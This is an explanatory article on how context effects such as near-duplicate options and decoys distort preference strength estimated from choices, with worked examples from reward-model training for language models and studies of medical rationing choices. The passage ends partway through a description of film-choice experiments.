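# Context effects in the measurement of preference strength from choices

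## How preference strength is estimated from choices

Preference strength, or intensity, is how much more a person values one option than another, as opposed to which of the two they rank higher. It is hard to observe directly, so economists, psychologists and, more recently, AI developers tend to infer it from how often people choose each option. Someone who picks tea over coffee nine times in ten presumably cares more about the difference than someone who picks it six times in ten. Much of the theory behind this inference comes from work the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in the late 1950s.

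An estimate of preference strength can depend on the menu, or choice set, which is the set of options a person is shown when choosing. From the 1970s on, experimenters reported that adding a third option can change how often people choose one of the original two relative to the other, sometimes even when hardly anyone picks the third. Such a change is called a context effect. Because preference strength is estimated from choice frequencies, the estimate changes too, and it is then unclear which menu, if any, gives the right one.

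### From choice frequencies to a utility gap

When one person chooses between two options, A and B, many times under the same conditions, a ranking records only that A comes above B. Cardinal utility gives the options numbers, u(A) and u(B), whose difference is meaningful as well as their order. The difference u(A) − u(B) is called the utility gap.

Preference strength can be estimated from choices only because people choose inconsistently. If a person always chose the option with the higher utility, their choices would be the same whether the gap in utility was tiny or huge. The standard model adds a random disturbance to each utility on each occasion and assumes the person picks the option with the higher total. A larger gap takes a larger disturbance to reverse, and large disturbances are rare, so reversals become less frequent as the gap grows. All the information about strength therefore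 comes from how often the person chooses the option they usually pass over.

Getting from a frequency to a number takes an assumption about the shape of the disturbances. The logit model assumes independent draws from one particular right-skewed curve, the Gumbel distribution, and the algebra then comes out cleanly:

P(A) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))]

P(B) has the same denominator, so dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels it and leaves exp(u(A) − u(B)). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

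ln[P(A) / P(B)] = u(A) − u(B)

The left side is the log-odds of the choice. A person who splits 60/40 has log-odds of ln(1.5), or 0.41. A person who splits 80/20 has log-odds of ln(4), or 1.39, which is more than three times as large. For two options, the logit model is also called the Bradley–Terry model. For more than two options, the denominator gains one term for each additional option.

Utilities estimated from choices have no natural zero, because adding 10 to every utility leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, restates the classical result that choices determine Bradley–Terry utilities up to an added constant, as long as the comparisons link all the items together. The unit of utility is set by the noise in the person's own choices. If that noise doubles, the same underlying gap in utility produces half the log-odds.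 Someone with strong preferences and noisy choices can therefore have the same 60/40 record as someone with weaker preferences and less noise.

### Why the size of the gap matters

A ranking is enough for many purposes, but not for decisions that trade a gain in one place against a loss in another. Training AI systems constantly involves such trade-offs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe it in *RLHF and IIA*, annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those picks so that it can score any response, and then tune the language model toward responses that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the fitting step as a binary logit on the difference between two scores. The score differences are therefore estimated utility gaps, and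 because the tuning maximises the average score, it favours the improvements with the larger estimated gaps when it has to trade one against another.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two models and three prompts. The first model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The second polishes the wording on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far ahead when the improvements are added up, by 100 units to 0.4.

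The same paper questions whether choice frequencies can supply those gaps at all. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without a medical error over one with it, and nearly everyone would also choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, so the logit model gives both improvements about the same size. Annotators also usually compare a given pair of responses only once, which is too few times to estimate a frequency, so the reward model has to rely on information from other pairs. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay for each improvement, collecting over 25,000 such judgments. Score differences learned from these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than score differences learned from plain choices. The comparison somewhat favors the payment method, because that model was trained on the same kind of label used to test it.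 The payments were also hypothetical. These limitations don't affect the spelling example, which shows that how reliably people choose one option over another doesn't always reflect how important the difference is.

Preference strength also matters when a decision involves more than one person. A bargaining rule for two parties typically weighs what each stands to gain, so it requires some measure of those gains.

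### Two conditions on menus

Suppose one accepts the logit reading for a pair. Whether the answer survives a change of menu depends on a condition with a long name, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Write P(x | S) for the probability of choosing x from menu S. IIA requires that

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | T) / P(y | T)

for all menus S and T that contain both x and y. The logit model implies it immediately. P(x | S) and P(y | S) share a denominator, which cancels, and the ratio is exp(u(x) − u(y)) whatever else is in S. Luce proved the converse as well. If IIA holds and every option has some chance of being picked, then the probabilities must have the logit form, a theorem that Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) restate and extend in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*.

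IIA is a demanding condition, but it is useful where it holds. *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, by Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, works through a case where a person picks x over z 45 percent of the time and y over z 35 percent of the time. Under IIA, these two rates imply that the person must pick x over y 60.3 percent of the time and split about 35, 23 and 42 percent among x, y and z when all three are available. In log-odds, x is 0.20 below z and y is 0.62 below z, so x is 0.42 above y. The gaps add up like distances along a ruler, and they are the same whichever menu an experimenter uses to measure them.

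A weaker condition is regularity, which requires only that adding options never raises the choice probability of an option already there:

P(x | S) ≥ P(x | T) whenever x is in S and S is part of T

Every random utility model satisfies regularity. In such a model, people choose the option with the highest utility after random variation, and the distribution of that variation does not depend on the menu. Suppose menu S is part of a larger menu T, and both contain x. Whenever x has the highest utility in T, it also has the highest utility in S, so people choose x from S at least as often as from T, as regularity requires.

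The logit model is one of many random utility models. Others let tastes vary across people, or allow the disturbances to be correlated, so that a person who happens to like one red bus today also likes the other. Some models that look quite different also belong to the family. In the psychologist Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects, a person repeatedly picks a feature at random and discards the options that lack it, and Tversky showed that a random utility model can reproduce the resulting choices.

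A violation of IIA therefore rules out the logit model but not other random utility models. Choices may still come from a fixed distribution of utilities, which a richer model might recover. A violation of regularity rules out every random utility model, whether or not the utilities are correlated across options. A model that still assumes stable values must then include the menu's effect on how people choose.

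With more than three options, random utility requires more than regularity, and it has held up fairly well in tests of the full set of requirements. Davis-Stober and colleagues report an experiment by McCausland and others in which participants chose from every menu of two or more options that could be formed from a master set. There was strong evidence against random utility for 4 of the 141 participants. However, the experiment was not designed to produce violations, unlike the menus discussed in the next few sections.

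### Where the third option sits

Three context effects dominate the literature, and they can be distinguished on a diagram with two attributes. The example here is adapted from the flight choice in Trueblood, Liu and colleagues' *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*. The horizontal axis shows cheapness and the vertical axis shows convenience of the departure time, so up and to the right is better. Flight X is convenient and expensive, at the upper left. Flight Y is cheap and inconvenient, at the lower right. A third flight is added where, in theory, it should make people more likely to choose X. X is then called the target, Y the competitor and the third flight the decoy.

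- **Similarity effect.** The newcomer sits right beside Y, slightly more convenient and slightly dearer, so that neither is clearly better. It takes more choices from Y, which it resembles, than from X.
- **Decoy effect**, also known as the attraction or asymmetric dominance effect. The newcomer sits just below and to the left of X. It is worse than X in both respects but still more convenient than Y. Hardly anyone chooses it, yet X gains.
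- **Compromise effect.** The newcomer sits beyond X, further up and further left, more convenient still and much more expensive. X used to be an extreme and is now the middle option, and it gains.

Each effect has a weak version, in which the probability of choosing X rises relative to that of choosing Y, and a strong version, in which the probability of choosing X itself rises. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that every version conflicts with IIA. They also show that only the strong versions conflict with regularity when the comparison is between a pair and the same pair plus one option.

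| Menu | X | Y | Third option | Estimated gap, X over Y | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y only | 50 | 50 | – | 0 | – |
| Plus a near-copy of Y | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0.69 | IIA |
| Plus a flight worse than X | 60 | 38 | 2 | 0.46 | IIA and regularity |
| Plus an extreme flight, weak effect | 45 | 30 | 25 | 0.41 | IIA |
| Plus an extreme flight, strong effect | 54 | 26 | 20 | 0.73 | IIA and regularity |

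Adding the near-copy changes the estimated gap more than adding the dominated flight does, but it rules out only the weaker model. The size of a change in the gap is therefore a poor guide to how many models it rules out.

Researchers normally define the similarity effect in its weak form and the decoy effect in its strong form. The distinction hardly matters for the decoy effect, because almost nobody chooses the decoy. It therefore takes almost no choices from the other options, and any relative gain for the target is close to an absolute gain. The compromise effect has respectable definitions in both forms.

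A random utility model can produce even the weak compromise effect only with a rather odd distribution of tastes. Tversky and the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson showed that the effect cannot occur if, as seems plausible, people whose favourite is the extreme flight are at least as likely as everyone else to rank X, its neighbour, above Y. When the extreme flight joins the menu, these people switch to it. Since they were at least as likely as the others to prefer X to Y, their switch cannot raise X's share among the people who remain.

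An option's position doesn't determine its effect either. A flight slightly worse than X is also similar to X, so adding it could make people choose X less often (the similarity effect) or more often (the decoy effect). Trueblood and colleagues describe all three effects as fragile, since a change as small as the layout of the options on a screen can make them vanish or reverse. It is safer to treat the definitions as descriptions of possible outcomes than as predictions.

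### One person or many

Everything so far concerned one person choosing repeatedly. Most real datasets pool choices from many people who each chose once or a few times, and the pooled choices can violate IIA even when no individual's choices do.

Xu and colleagues give an example with three messages that guess someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population loves dogs, and the other half loves cats and is indifferent between "cat" and "feline". Offered "dog" and "cat", the population splits 50/50. Offered all three, it splits 50/25/25. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" choices has doubled, although nobody's preferences have changed.

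The result also holds when people are less single-minded. Suppose each person follows the logit model exactly. Dog lovers favour "dog" over either cat word by 9 to 1, and cat lovers favour either cat word over "dog" by 9 to 1. Choices between "dog" and "cat" alone still split 50/50. With all three words on offer, dog lovers choose "dog" with probability 9/11 and cat lovers with probability 1/19, which averages to 43.5 percent, while "cat" gets 28.2 percent. An analyst who fits one logit model to the pooled choices finds a gap of 0 on the first menu and 0.43 on the second, even though each person's gaps are the same on both.

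Averaging across people, by contrast, preserves regularity. If each person's probability of choosing x falls or stays the same when the menu grows, so does the average of those probabilities. A population that violates regularity must therefore contain at least one person who violates it, provided the same mix of people faced both menus. Davis-Stober and colleagues similarly point out that if every member of a population shows the same strong context effect, the population shows it too. If the effects are weak, the population can show almost any pattern. For example, two people can each show a similarity effect while the average of their choice probabilities shows none.

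Reward models mostly learn from pairs, and data from pairs alone would not have revealed the problem. In the pet example, all three possible pairs split 50/50, which is also what a single logit model with three equal utilities predicts. The two accounts make different predictions only when all three words appear together. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that when utilities are normally distributed and possibly correlated, pairwise choices are consistent with infinitely many patterns of correlation, but choices from sets of three are enough to determine the pattern.

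### Three conditions with one name

The condition above is Luce's version of "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It compares the choice probabilities of the same chooser, or the same population, across different menus. The term has at least two other well-known meanings, and arguments about AI and collective decisions sometimes switch between these meanings.

In voting theory, the economist Kenneth Arrow's condition applies to rules that combine many people's rankings into one social ranking. It requires that society's ordering of two candidates depend only on how the voters order those two. It covers cases where the candidates stay the same but voters' opinions of a third candidate change, and it does not involve probabilities. A large decoy effect in a voter's choices has no bearing on whether a voting rule meets Arrow's condition.

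John Nash's condition comes from bargaining theory. If two parties would settle on an agreement, they should still settle on it when other agreements become unavailable, provided that agreement and the fallback remain. The condition involves a changing menu, but it concerns which single outcome a bargaining rule selects.

Some of the confusion is understandable, because Arrow also worked on individual choice, where he used a condition much like Nash's: removing options that a person would not have chosen should not change what they choose. Luce regarded his own axiom as the probabilistic version of Arrow's principle. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues support this view by showing that Luce's axiom holds exactly when the set of options a person might choose obeys Arrow's condition on individual choice and the probabilities within that set keep their proportions as the menu shrinks. When every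 option has some chance of being chosen, the first part holds trivially, so the axiom requires only that the proportions stay the same. The logit model converts those proportions into utility gaps. A bargaining rule can therefore satisfy Nash's condition and still settle a decision using estimated gaps that would have been different if the parties had seen another menu.

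## Near-duplicate options: one short answer against three long ones

The best-known objection to Luce's condition came in the economist Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Debreu imagined a music lover choosing between a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and a recording of the Debussy quartet. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) retells the case with a listener who leans toward Beethoven. Then a second recording of the Eighth becomes available, by the same orchestra under a different conductor. The two recordings split the Beethoven choices, and Debussy becomes the most likely single choice.

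Suppose the listener chose Beethoven over Debussy 60 percent of the time. Adding a second recording of the Eighth presumably wouldn't change how often they want Debussy, so the shares would be 30 percent for each Beethoven recording and 40 percent for Debussy. IIA instead fixes the ratio of each Beethoven recording to Debussy at 3 to 2, which gives shares of 37.5, 37.5 and 25 percent that are hard to believe. With the 30, 30 and 40 percent shares, the estimated gap between the first Beethoven recording and Debussy changes from +0.41 on the menu of two to −0.29 on the menu of three.

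The logit model gets this wrong because it adds an independent random term to the value of each option, whereas anything that draws the listener to Beethoven on a given evening draws them to both recordings. The economist Daniel McFadden's 1974 version of the example, with a car, a blue bus and a red bus, became the standard one in travel research.

### Elimination by aspects

Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, replaced the independent disturbances with a process of elimination. Each option is a set of aspects, which are features it either has or lacks, and each aspect has a weight. The person picks an aspect at random, with heavier aspects more likely to be picked, and drops every option without it. They repeat this until only one option is left. An aspect that all the remaining options share eliminates nothing, so it doesn't affect the choice.

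For three options A, B and C, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = w(A only)/K + [w(A and B)/K] × P(A beats B) + [w(A and C)/K] × P(A beats C)

Here w(A only) is the total weight of the aspects only A has, w(A and B) is the total weight of those A shares with B alone, and K is the total weight of all the aspects that at least one option lacks. The three terms correspond to the three ways A can win: outright, after a shared aspect has left only A and B, or after a shared aspect has left only A and C.

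Suppose the Debussy quartet has aspects worth 4, and the two Beethoven recordings share aspects worth 5 and each have an aspect of their own worth 1. Either recording still beats Debussy in a pair by 6 to 4, as before. With all three on offer, K is 11, so Debussy wins 4/11 of the time, or 36 percent, and each Beethoven recording wins (1 + 5 × ½)/11, or 32 percent. If the two recordings had all their aspects in common, the shares would be 40, 30 and 30 percent. If they had none in common, Debussy's share would fall to 25 percent, as Luce's model predicts. How far the estimated gap moves therefore depends on how much the two recordings overlap.

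The evidence for the effect was decent but patchy. Becker and DeGroot (1974), in *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects*, report a 1963 experiment on the kind of situation Debreu had described. Tversky's tests used repeated choices by the same individuals, because the theory concerns one person's shifting attention. According to Exploring Economics, an online learning platform, elimination by aspects predicted best when people chose among gambles or college applicants, but not in a task with dot patterns. Tversky's hypothesis had two parts. If x and y are similar and z is different, adding y should reduce the probability of choosing x proportionally more than that of choosing z, and adding x should reduce the probability of choosing y proportionally more than that of choosing z. Davis-Stober and colleagues point out that much of the data supported only one part at a time.

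### Four answers about Oppenheimer

Xu and colleagues showed that near-duplicate answers can affect a reward model. Their experiment used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer in a few words, while GPT-4 tended to add who Oppenheimer was and what he was known for.

The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries each. In one set, each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer. In the other, each had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 was also the annotator, instructed to choose as someone who wanted to learn more on a random 70 percent of queries and as someone who wanted a concise answer on the rest. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time in both sets. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

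After training on pairs, the reward model predicted the preferred answer about 70 percent of the time and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. After training on sets of four, with the simulated annotators' preferences unchanged, its accuracy fell below 50 percent, worse than guessing, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

A short derivation explains the reversal. Let p be the share of choices that go to the long kind of answer, and suppose that people who want a long answer don't care which one they get. Each of the three long answers then receives p/3 of the choices, and the short one receives 1 − p. A logit model fitted to these choices gives

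score(long) − score(short) = ln[(p/3) / (1 − p)] = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln 3

The first term is the gap that pairs would give. The second is an error of 1.10 that doesn't depend on p at all.

| Share preferring the long kind | Gap from pairs | Gap from one short and three long |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | −1.50 |
| 60% | +0.41 | −0.69 |
| 70% | +0.85 | −0.25 |
| 75% | +1.10 | 0 |
| 90% | +2.20 | +1.10 |

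The sign is wrong whenever p is between 1/2 and 3/4. Under the logit model, three long answers as good as the short one would together win 75 percent of the time, because each has its own random disturbance. If they win only 70 percent, the estimate for each is therefore lower than for the short one. With k near-copies, the error is ln k, so someone writing the menu could make an option that 90 percent of people prefer look inferior by including ten versions of it.

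The paper's explanation misstates what IIA implies. It describes an annotator who picks the concise answer over one informative answer with probability 2/5, and states that IIA would raise this to 2/3 when there are three informative answers. IIA would lower it to 2/11. A fitted logit model would predict 2/3 for the concise answer against one informative answer if the concise answer had kept its 2/5 share on the menu of four.

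The experiment used only one prompt, although Xu and colleagues report similar results with others, and a simulated annotator made all the choices. The annotator's instructions also specified two groups, one favoring each kind of answer. The experiment therefore shows what happens to the scores if annotators treat long answers as near-duplicates, but it doesn't test how closely real annotators come to doing so.

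Xu and colleagues also prove a more general version, in which a language model fills each menu at random. Suppose a fraction ζ of its answers are of the kind most people prefer, and each menu holds n answers. As the data grow, training settles on the less popular kind if n is at least 3 and the share of people preferring the popular kind is below

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ)

F is the average proportion of popular answers on menus that contain both kinds. In the simulations, 60 percent of people preferred one kind, and the starting model produced that kind 80 percent of the time. With four answers per menu, F is 0.66, which is above 0.60, so the popular kind loses. The popular answers looked bad because the starting model was already good at producing them. The problem could also arise outside experiments, for instance when a customer-service agent picks one of several replies drafted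 by an AI and the developer trains on the pick.

### What pairs avoid

When n is 2, F equals 1/2 for every value of ζ. A menu of two that contains both kinds has one of each, so no second long answer can take choices from the first. Whichever kind has a majority therefore gets the higher score. Pairs of two long answers split evenly, which is consistent with equal scores and so doesn't distort them.

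In the Oppenheimer format, the obvious way to convert choices into pairs fails. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping the longer menus and converting each choice afterwards, as a heuristic that might be more robust. But if the chosen answer is counted as beating each of the others, a long answer beats the short one only once when it is picked, while the short answer beats three long ones. If annotators pick a long answer in a fraction p of queries, the long kind wins p comparisons against the short kind for every 3(1 − p) it loses, and the fitted gap is again ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln 3. A complete ranking of the four answers would fix this, because people who want a long answer would place all three above the short one, and each such ranking would then count as three wins for the long kind instead of one.

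The training method matters too. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and tunes the language model on the choices themselves. It has the same optimum as the standard method, so it is also safe with pairs and fails with longer lists. Two other methods can fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which is meant to reproduce the diversity of people's tastes, measures a message's value by the probability of producing it. If 60 percent of people prefer the first kind of message, the method makes each message of that kind 1.5 times as probable as each of the second. With ten messages of each kind, the first kind makes up 60 percent of the output, as intended. With ten of the first and a hundred of the second, it makes up 13 percent. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration, which trains the model to make the chosen response more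 probable than the rejected one by some margin. They expect both methods to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words can be phrased in far more ways than one that takes ten. They did not test this on a real language model.

Choices between two options can overstate preference strength when the options are alike. The statistician L. J. Savage suggested an example with a pony, a bicycle, and the same bicycle with a small improvement such as a speedometer. Someone torn between the pony and the plain bicycle would still be roughly torn if the bicycle had a speedometer, yet they would choose the better bicycle over the plain one every time. In a logit model, that consistency implies that the speedometer is worth an enormous amount. Since logit gaps add up, the better bicycle should then be chosen over the pony nearly every time. Elimination by aspects avoids this because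 it ignores the aspects the bicycles share when comparing them. Even a tiny weight on the speedometer then decides between the bicycles, but it barely affects the choice between the better bicycle and the pony.

Something like this shows up in data. Rieskamp and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Mellers and others with three gambles of about equal expected value:

- A: a 29 percent chance of $3
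- B: a 5 percent chance of $17.50
- C: a 9 percent chance of $9.70

Converted to percentages, participants' judgments of how strongly they preferred each gamble imply that they chose A over B 59 percent of the time and B over C 72 percent of the time. The corresponding log-odds gaps, 0.36 and 0.94, should add up to 1.31, which means A should beat C 79 percent of the time, but the figure was 51 percent. Mellers and a colleague argued that because B and C have such similar odds of winning, people attend mostly to the prize, which is much larger for B. The large gap between B and C therefore reflects how easy they are to compare as well as how much better B is. Near-duplicates can also distort a reward model when developers spread them across a dataset of pairs, a separate problem discussed later using cloned descriptions of Paris.

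### Nests and mixtures

Economists responded to Debreu's example by letting the disturbances of similar options move together. In a nested logit model, the analyst sorts the options into groups, called nests, and allows correlation within each nest but not between nests. IIA still holds for two options in the same nest. In the Oppenheimer case the three long answers would form a nest and the short answer would stand alone. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 then measures how separate the long answers are, and the log-odds of one long answer against the short one are

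Δ − (1 − λ) ln 3

where Δ is the gap in a pair. When λ is 1 this is the ordinary logit model. As λ approaches 0, the long answers become pure duplicates and the full error of ln 3 appears, where the analyst can correct it.

The correction requires menus that vary. If every query has one short answer and three long ones, the data yield only one number, −0.25, which fits Δ = −0.25 with λ = 1, Δ = +0.30 with λ = ½, and Δ = +0.85 with λ near 0. Adding some pairs, or some menus with two long answers, determines which combination is right.

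A mixed logit model can account for similarity without nests. It lets the weights people put on an option's features vary from person to person, so the utilities of similar options rise and fall together. In an example from Rieskamp and colleagues, a luxury car and a cheap car each have half the market. When a second cheap car arrives, buyers who care mostly about price divide between the two cheap cars, and the luxury car keeps its half. The earlier population of dog lovers and cat lovers, each following a logit model, is a mixed logit with two types. McFadden and the economist Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that, under fairly general conditions, mixed logit models can approximate any random utility model.

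Rieskamp and colleagues criticize that flexibility because nests are often ad hoc, and because a mixed logit can describe many kinds of similarity effect after the fact without predicting which one a new option will cause. This is a bigger problem for text than for cars. "Cat" and "feline" obviously belong in one nest, but two essays can share a conclusion and differ in tone, and an analyst would have to decide, or learn from data, how much they overlap. The longer menus that distort a plain logit model's estimates can help a richer model learn this overlap, because they can reveal the correlations that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed choices between pairs do not determine.

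It is harder to say what the recovered +0.85 measures about preference strength. A 70/30 split between one long and one short answer could come from independent noise on every option, in which case three long answers would win 87.5 percent of the time against the short one. It could also come from a leaning that all the long answers share, in which case they would still win 70 percent of the time, as they did with Xu and colleagues' simulated annotators. A shared leaning has two possible sources. In elimination by aspects, one person's attention shifts between occasions, and +0.85 describes how that person's choices divide between long and short answers. In a mixed logit, different people want different things, and when each of them is nearly certain of their own choice, +0.85 mostly reflects how many people prefer each length. It would be the same if the 30 percent who wanted a short answer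 cared ten times as much as everyone else. Distinguishing the two sources requires repeated choices from the same people, which reward-model datasets seldom contain.

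## A dominated option: choosing who gets a ventilator

Adding a near-duplicate of an option makes people choose the original less often. In 1982 the consumer researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding a similar option can also make people choose the original more often, provided the added option is plainly worse. Their participants chose between two options and later chose again with a plainly worse option, the decoy, added. The decoy raised the share of choices that went to the target, the option it resembled.

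This was a surprise because regularity had held in every earlier test. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, recall that Luce, responding to Tversky's findings on similarity, called it the one axiom of rational choice that no data had yet violated. The models that account for the two Beethoven recordings all satisfy regularity, so none can explain how adding a recording that nobody wants could make people more likely to choose the one beside it.

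Researchers have since reported the decoy effect in people's choices among consumer goods, gambles, political candidates and job applicants, and in the choices of honeybees and slime mould. But Trendl (2019), in *Essays on context effects in behavioural economics*, found about as many animal studies with conflicting results as studies that reported the effect.

### One ventilator and three patients

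Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical*, tested the effect in a choice between people. In the scenario, several Covid-19 patients would die without a ventilator, and only one was available. Participants learned that a computer algorithm had estimated two figures for each patient.

| Patient | Chance of surviving with the ventilator | Life expectancy after surviving |
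|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11 years |
| B | 21% | 15 years |
| D | 16% | 13 years |
| E | 16% | 22 years |

D is worse than B on both figures, but would live two years longer than A if both survived. B is therefore the target, A the competitor and D the decoy. Huber and his colleagues had classified decoys by the attributes on which they are worse than the target. A range decoy is worse only on the target's weaker attribute. For B that is the chance of survival, so a patient with a 16 percent chance and 15 years would be a range decoy. A frequency decoy is worse only on the stronger attribute, like a patient with a 21 percent chance and 13 years. D is worse on both, so D is a range-frequency decoy.

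The lay sample was 2,007 American crowd workers, half from Amazon Mechanical Turk and half from Prolific, who took part in August 2020 for a dollar each. About half of them decided who would get a ventilator. The others decided who would get a dose of remdesivir, an antiviral drug, and their patients' figures were all one unit higher. These patients would do better with the drug, but nothing indicated that they would die without it. Each person saw only one menu: A and B, A and B with D, or A and B with E. In early 2021, 1,256 doctors, nurses and other clinicians at a health system in the northeastern United States answered the ventilator version, but none of them saw the menu with E.

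Everyone then answered two check questions in which the patients were equal on one figure and one patient was better on the other. The table excludes anyone who picked the worse patient in either question. Judging by the sample sizes, that was about 7 percent of the laypeople and 3 percent of the clinicians.

| Group and treatment | Menu | People | A | B | Third patient | Estimated gap, A over B |
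|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, ventilator | A, B | 319 | 63% | 37% | – | 0.53 |
| | A, B, D | 320 | 49% | 49% | 1% | 0 |
| | A, B, E | 315 | 55% | 30% | 16% | 0.61 |
| Laypeople, remdesivir | A, B | 306 | 59% | 41% | – | 0.36 |
| | A, B, D | 298 | 54% | 45% | 1% | 0.18 |
| | A, B, E | 300 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.41 |
| Clinicians, ventilator | A, B | 602 | 62% | 38% | – | 0.49 |
| | A, B, D | 620 | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0.20 |

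When laypeople chose which of two patients should get the ventilator, A led B by 0.53 in log-odds. When D was added to the menu, the lead fell to zero, although only about 1 percent of people chose D. B's share rose by 12 percentage points, so this violates regularity as well as IIA. People were randomly assigned to menus, so differences in taste between the groups are unlikely to explain the change. If the shares are accurate, at least 12 in 100 such laypeople would give the ventilator to A when only A and B need it, but to B when D needs it too. Among clinicians, B's share rose by seven percentage points and A's lead fell by more than half.

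Adding patient E makes B the middle option, which tests for a compromise effect. Adding E did not increase choices of B relative to A in either experiment with laypeople.

The remdesivir result is weaker. B rose from 41 to 45 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the rise was only about one point before the exclusions. Heydari and colleagues suggest that people engaged less with a decision that was not described as life or death. They also point out that B's share rose from 35 to 49 percent among participants from Prolific. The overall figures imply that it fell from roughly 47 to 41 percent among the Mechanical Turk workers. Splitting a sample after seeing the results can easily produce spurious patterns, so this explanation needs a new experiment. The true effects in the two scenarios may also differ little. Approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from the table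 are 0.21 to 0.85 for the ventilator shift and −0.14 to 0.51 for the remdesivir shift, and both are compatible with a single effect of about 0.36.

People's stated principles do not clearly show which menu gives the right gap. Heydari and colleagues asked participants which rationing policy a hospital should adopt. Among laypeople in the ventilator version, 17 percent favoured prioritising the patient most likely to survive, who is A. Another 20 percent favoured prioritising either the longest life expectancy or the highest product of survival chance and life expectancy, and both of those policies put B ahead of A. But the survival policy had a higher average approval rating, 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for each of the other two.

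People's choices also often conflicted with the policies they favoured. Of 770 laypeople whose favourite policy clearly implied choosing one particular patient, 43 percent had chosen a different one, as had 44 percent of 494 clinicians in the same position. Heydari and colleagues think people constructed their preferences from the patients they were comparing. Alternatively, a person can favour one policy and still give weight to others in a particular case. The researchers reply that a policy is by definition a rule for all cases, and that participants could have answered "other". Neither interpretation is a reason to choose 0.53 over 0 as an estimate of how strongly people prefer A.

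### Numbers, photographs and flavours

Participants knew each patient mainly by two numbers, which may matter. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 experiments in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. For example, people chose among hotel rooms shown in photographs, or drank normal cherry, normal grape and half-strength grape Kool-Aid. Samples ranged from 68 to 681 people.

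Adding a decoy raised the target's share in three of the experiments, by at most five points, and lowered it in 14. The only change that reached conventional significance was a drop in the share of one brand of spring water, from 70 to 52 percent, when the researchers added another spring water named Duck Fart. Frederick and colleagues knew of five published studies that had found a decoy effect with realistic options, and could not replicate any of them.

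They then presented the same options in different ways. In one experiment, 507 people chose between a safe gamble, with a 73 percent chance of $197, and a risky one, with a 28 percent chance of $516. The decoy was a 23 percent chance of $507, which is worse than the risky gamble in both respects. When the odds appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14 to 28 percent. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 24 percent without the decoy and 26 percent with it. In a second experiment, with 791 people and smaller prizes, the share rose from 21 to 37 percent with numbers and from 34 to 35 percent with wheels.

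People read the wheels fairly accurately. In a third experiment, their average estimate for the safe gamble was 71 percent, close to the true 73. Half of them gave their estimates before choosing, and the decoy still had no effect.

Even without a decoy, replacing the numbers with wheels moved the estimated gap between the two gambles by 0.66 in each of the first two experiments. That is more than the decoy moved the gap between patients A and B.

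Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reached a similar conclusion in 2014 after testing 91 choice scenarios. *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) reports that Yang and Lynn found a significant decoy effect in only 24 percent of the purely numerical scenarios and 4 percent of those that used pictures or verbal descriptions.

### The reply, and a test with films

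Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that many of these experiments could not have been expected to show the effect. Trendl lists the five conditions that, on their account, can suppress it:

- people already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor
- they fail to notice that the decoy is inferior
- their prior preferences differ widely from one another
- the decoy is repellent
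- the decoy is so attractive that many people choose it

Some of these exceptions clearly apply. Frederick and colleagues' decoys included a mouldy orange and an earwax-flavoured jelly bean, and people may reasonably have avoided the options next to them. But researchers can use a list of five exceptions to excuse almost any failure if they consult it only after seeing the results. A better test would be designed to avoid the exceptions from the start.

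Trendl attempted this with films, in experiments published with colleagues in 2021. Participants rated a few hundred well-known films from 1 to 7, and a program used each person's ratings to build their menus. The target and competitor had the same rating, at least 4, and the decoy was meant to resemble the target but was rated at least three points lower. Each pair of target and competitor appeared twice, once with a decoy for each film. In the first experiment, the 101 participants chose the target half the time, but they had often not seen the decoy and target as similar. For the second, Trendl selected decoys and targets that a separate group of 60 people had judged similar.

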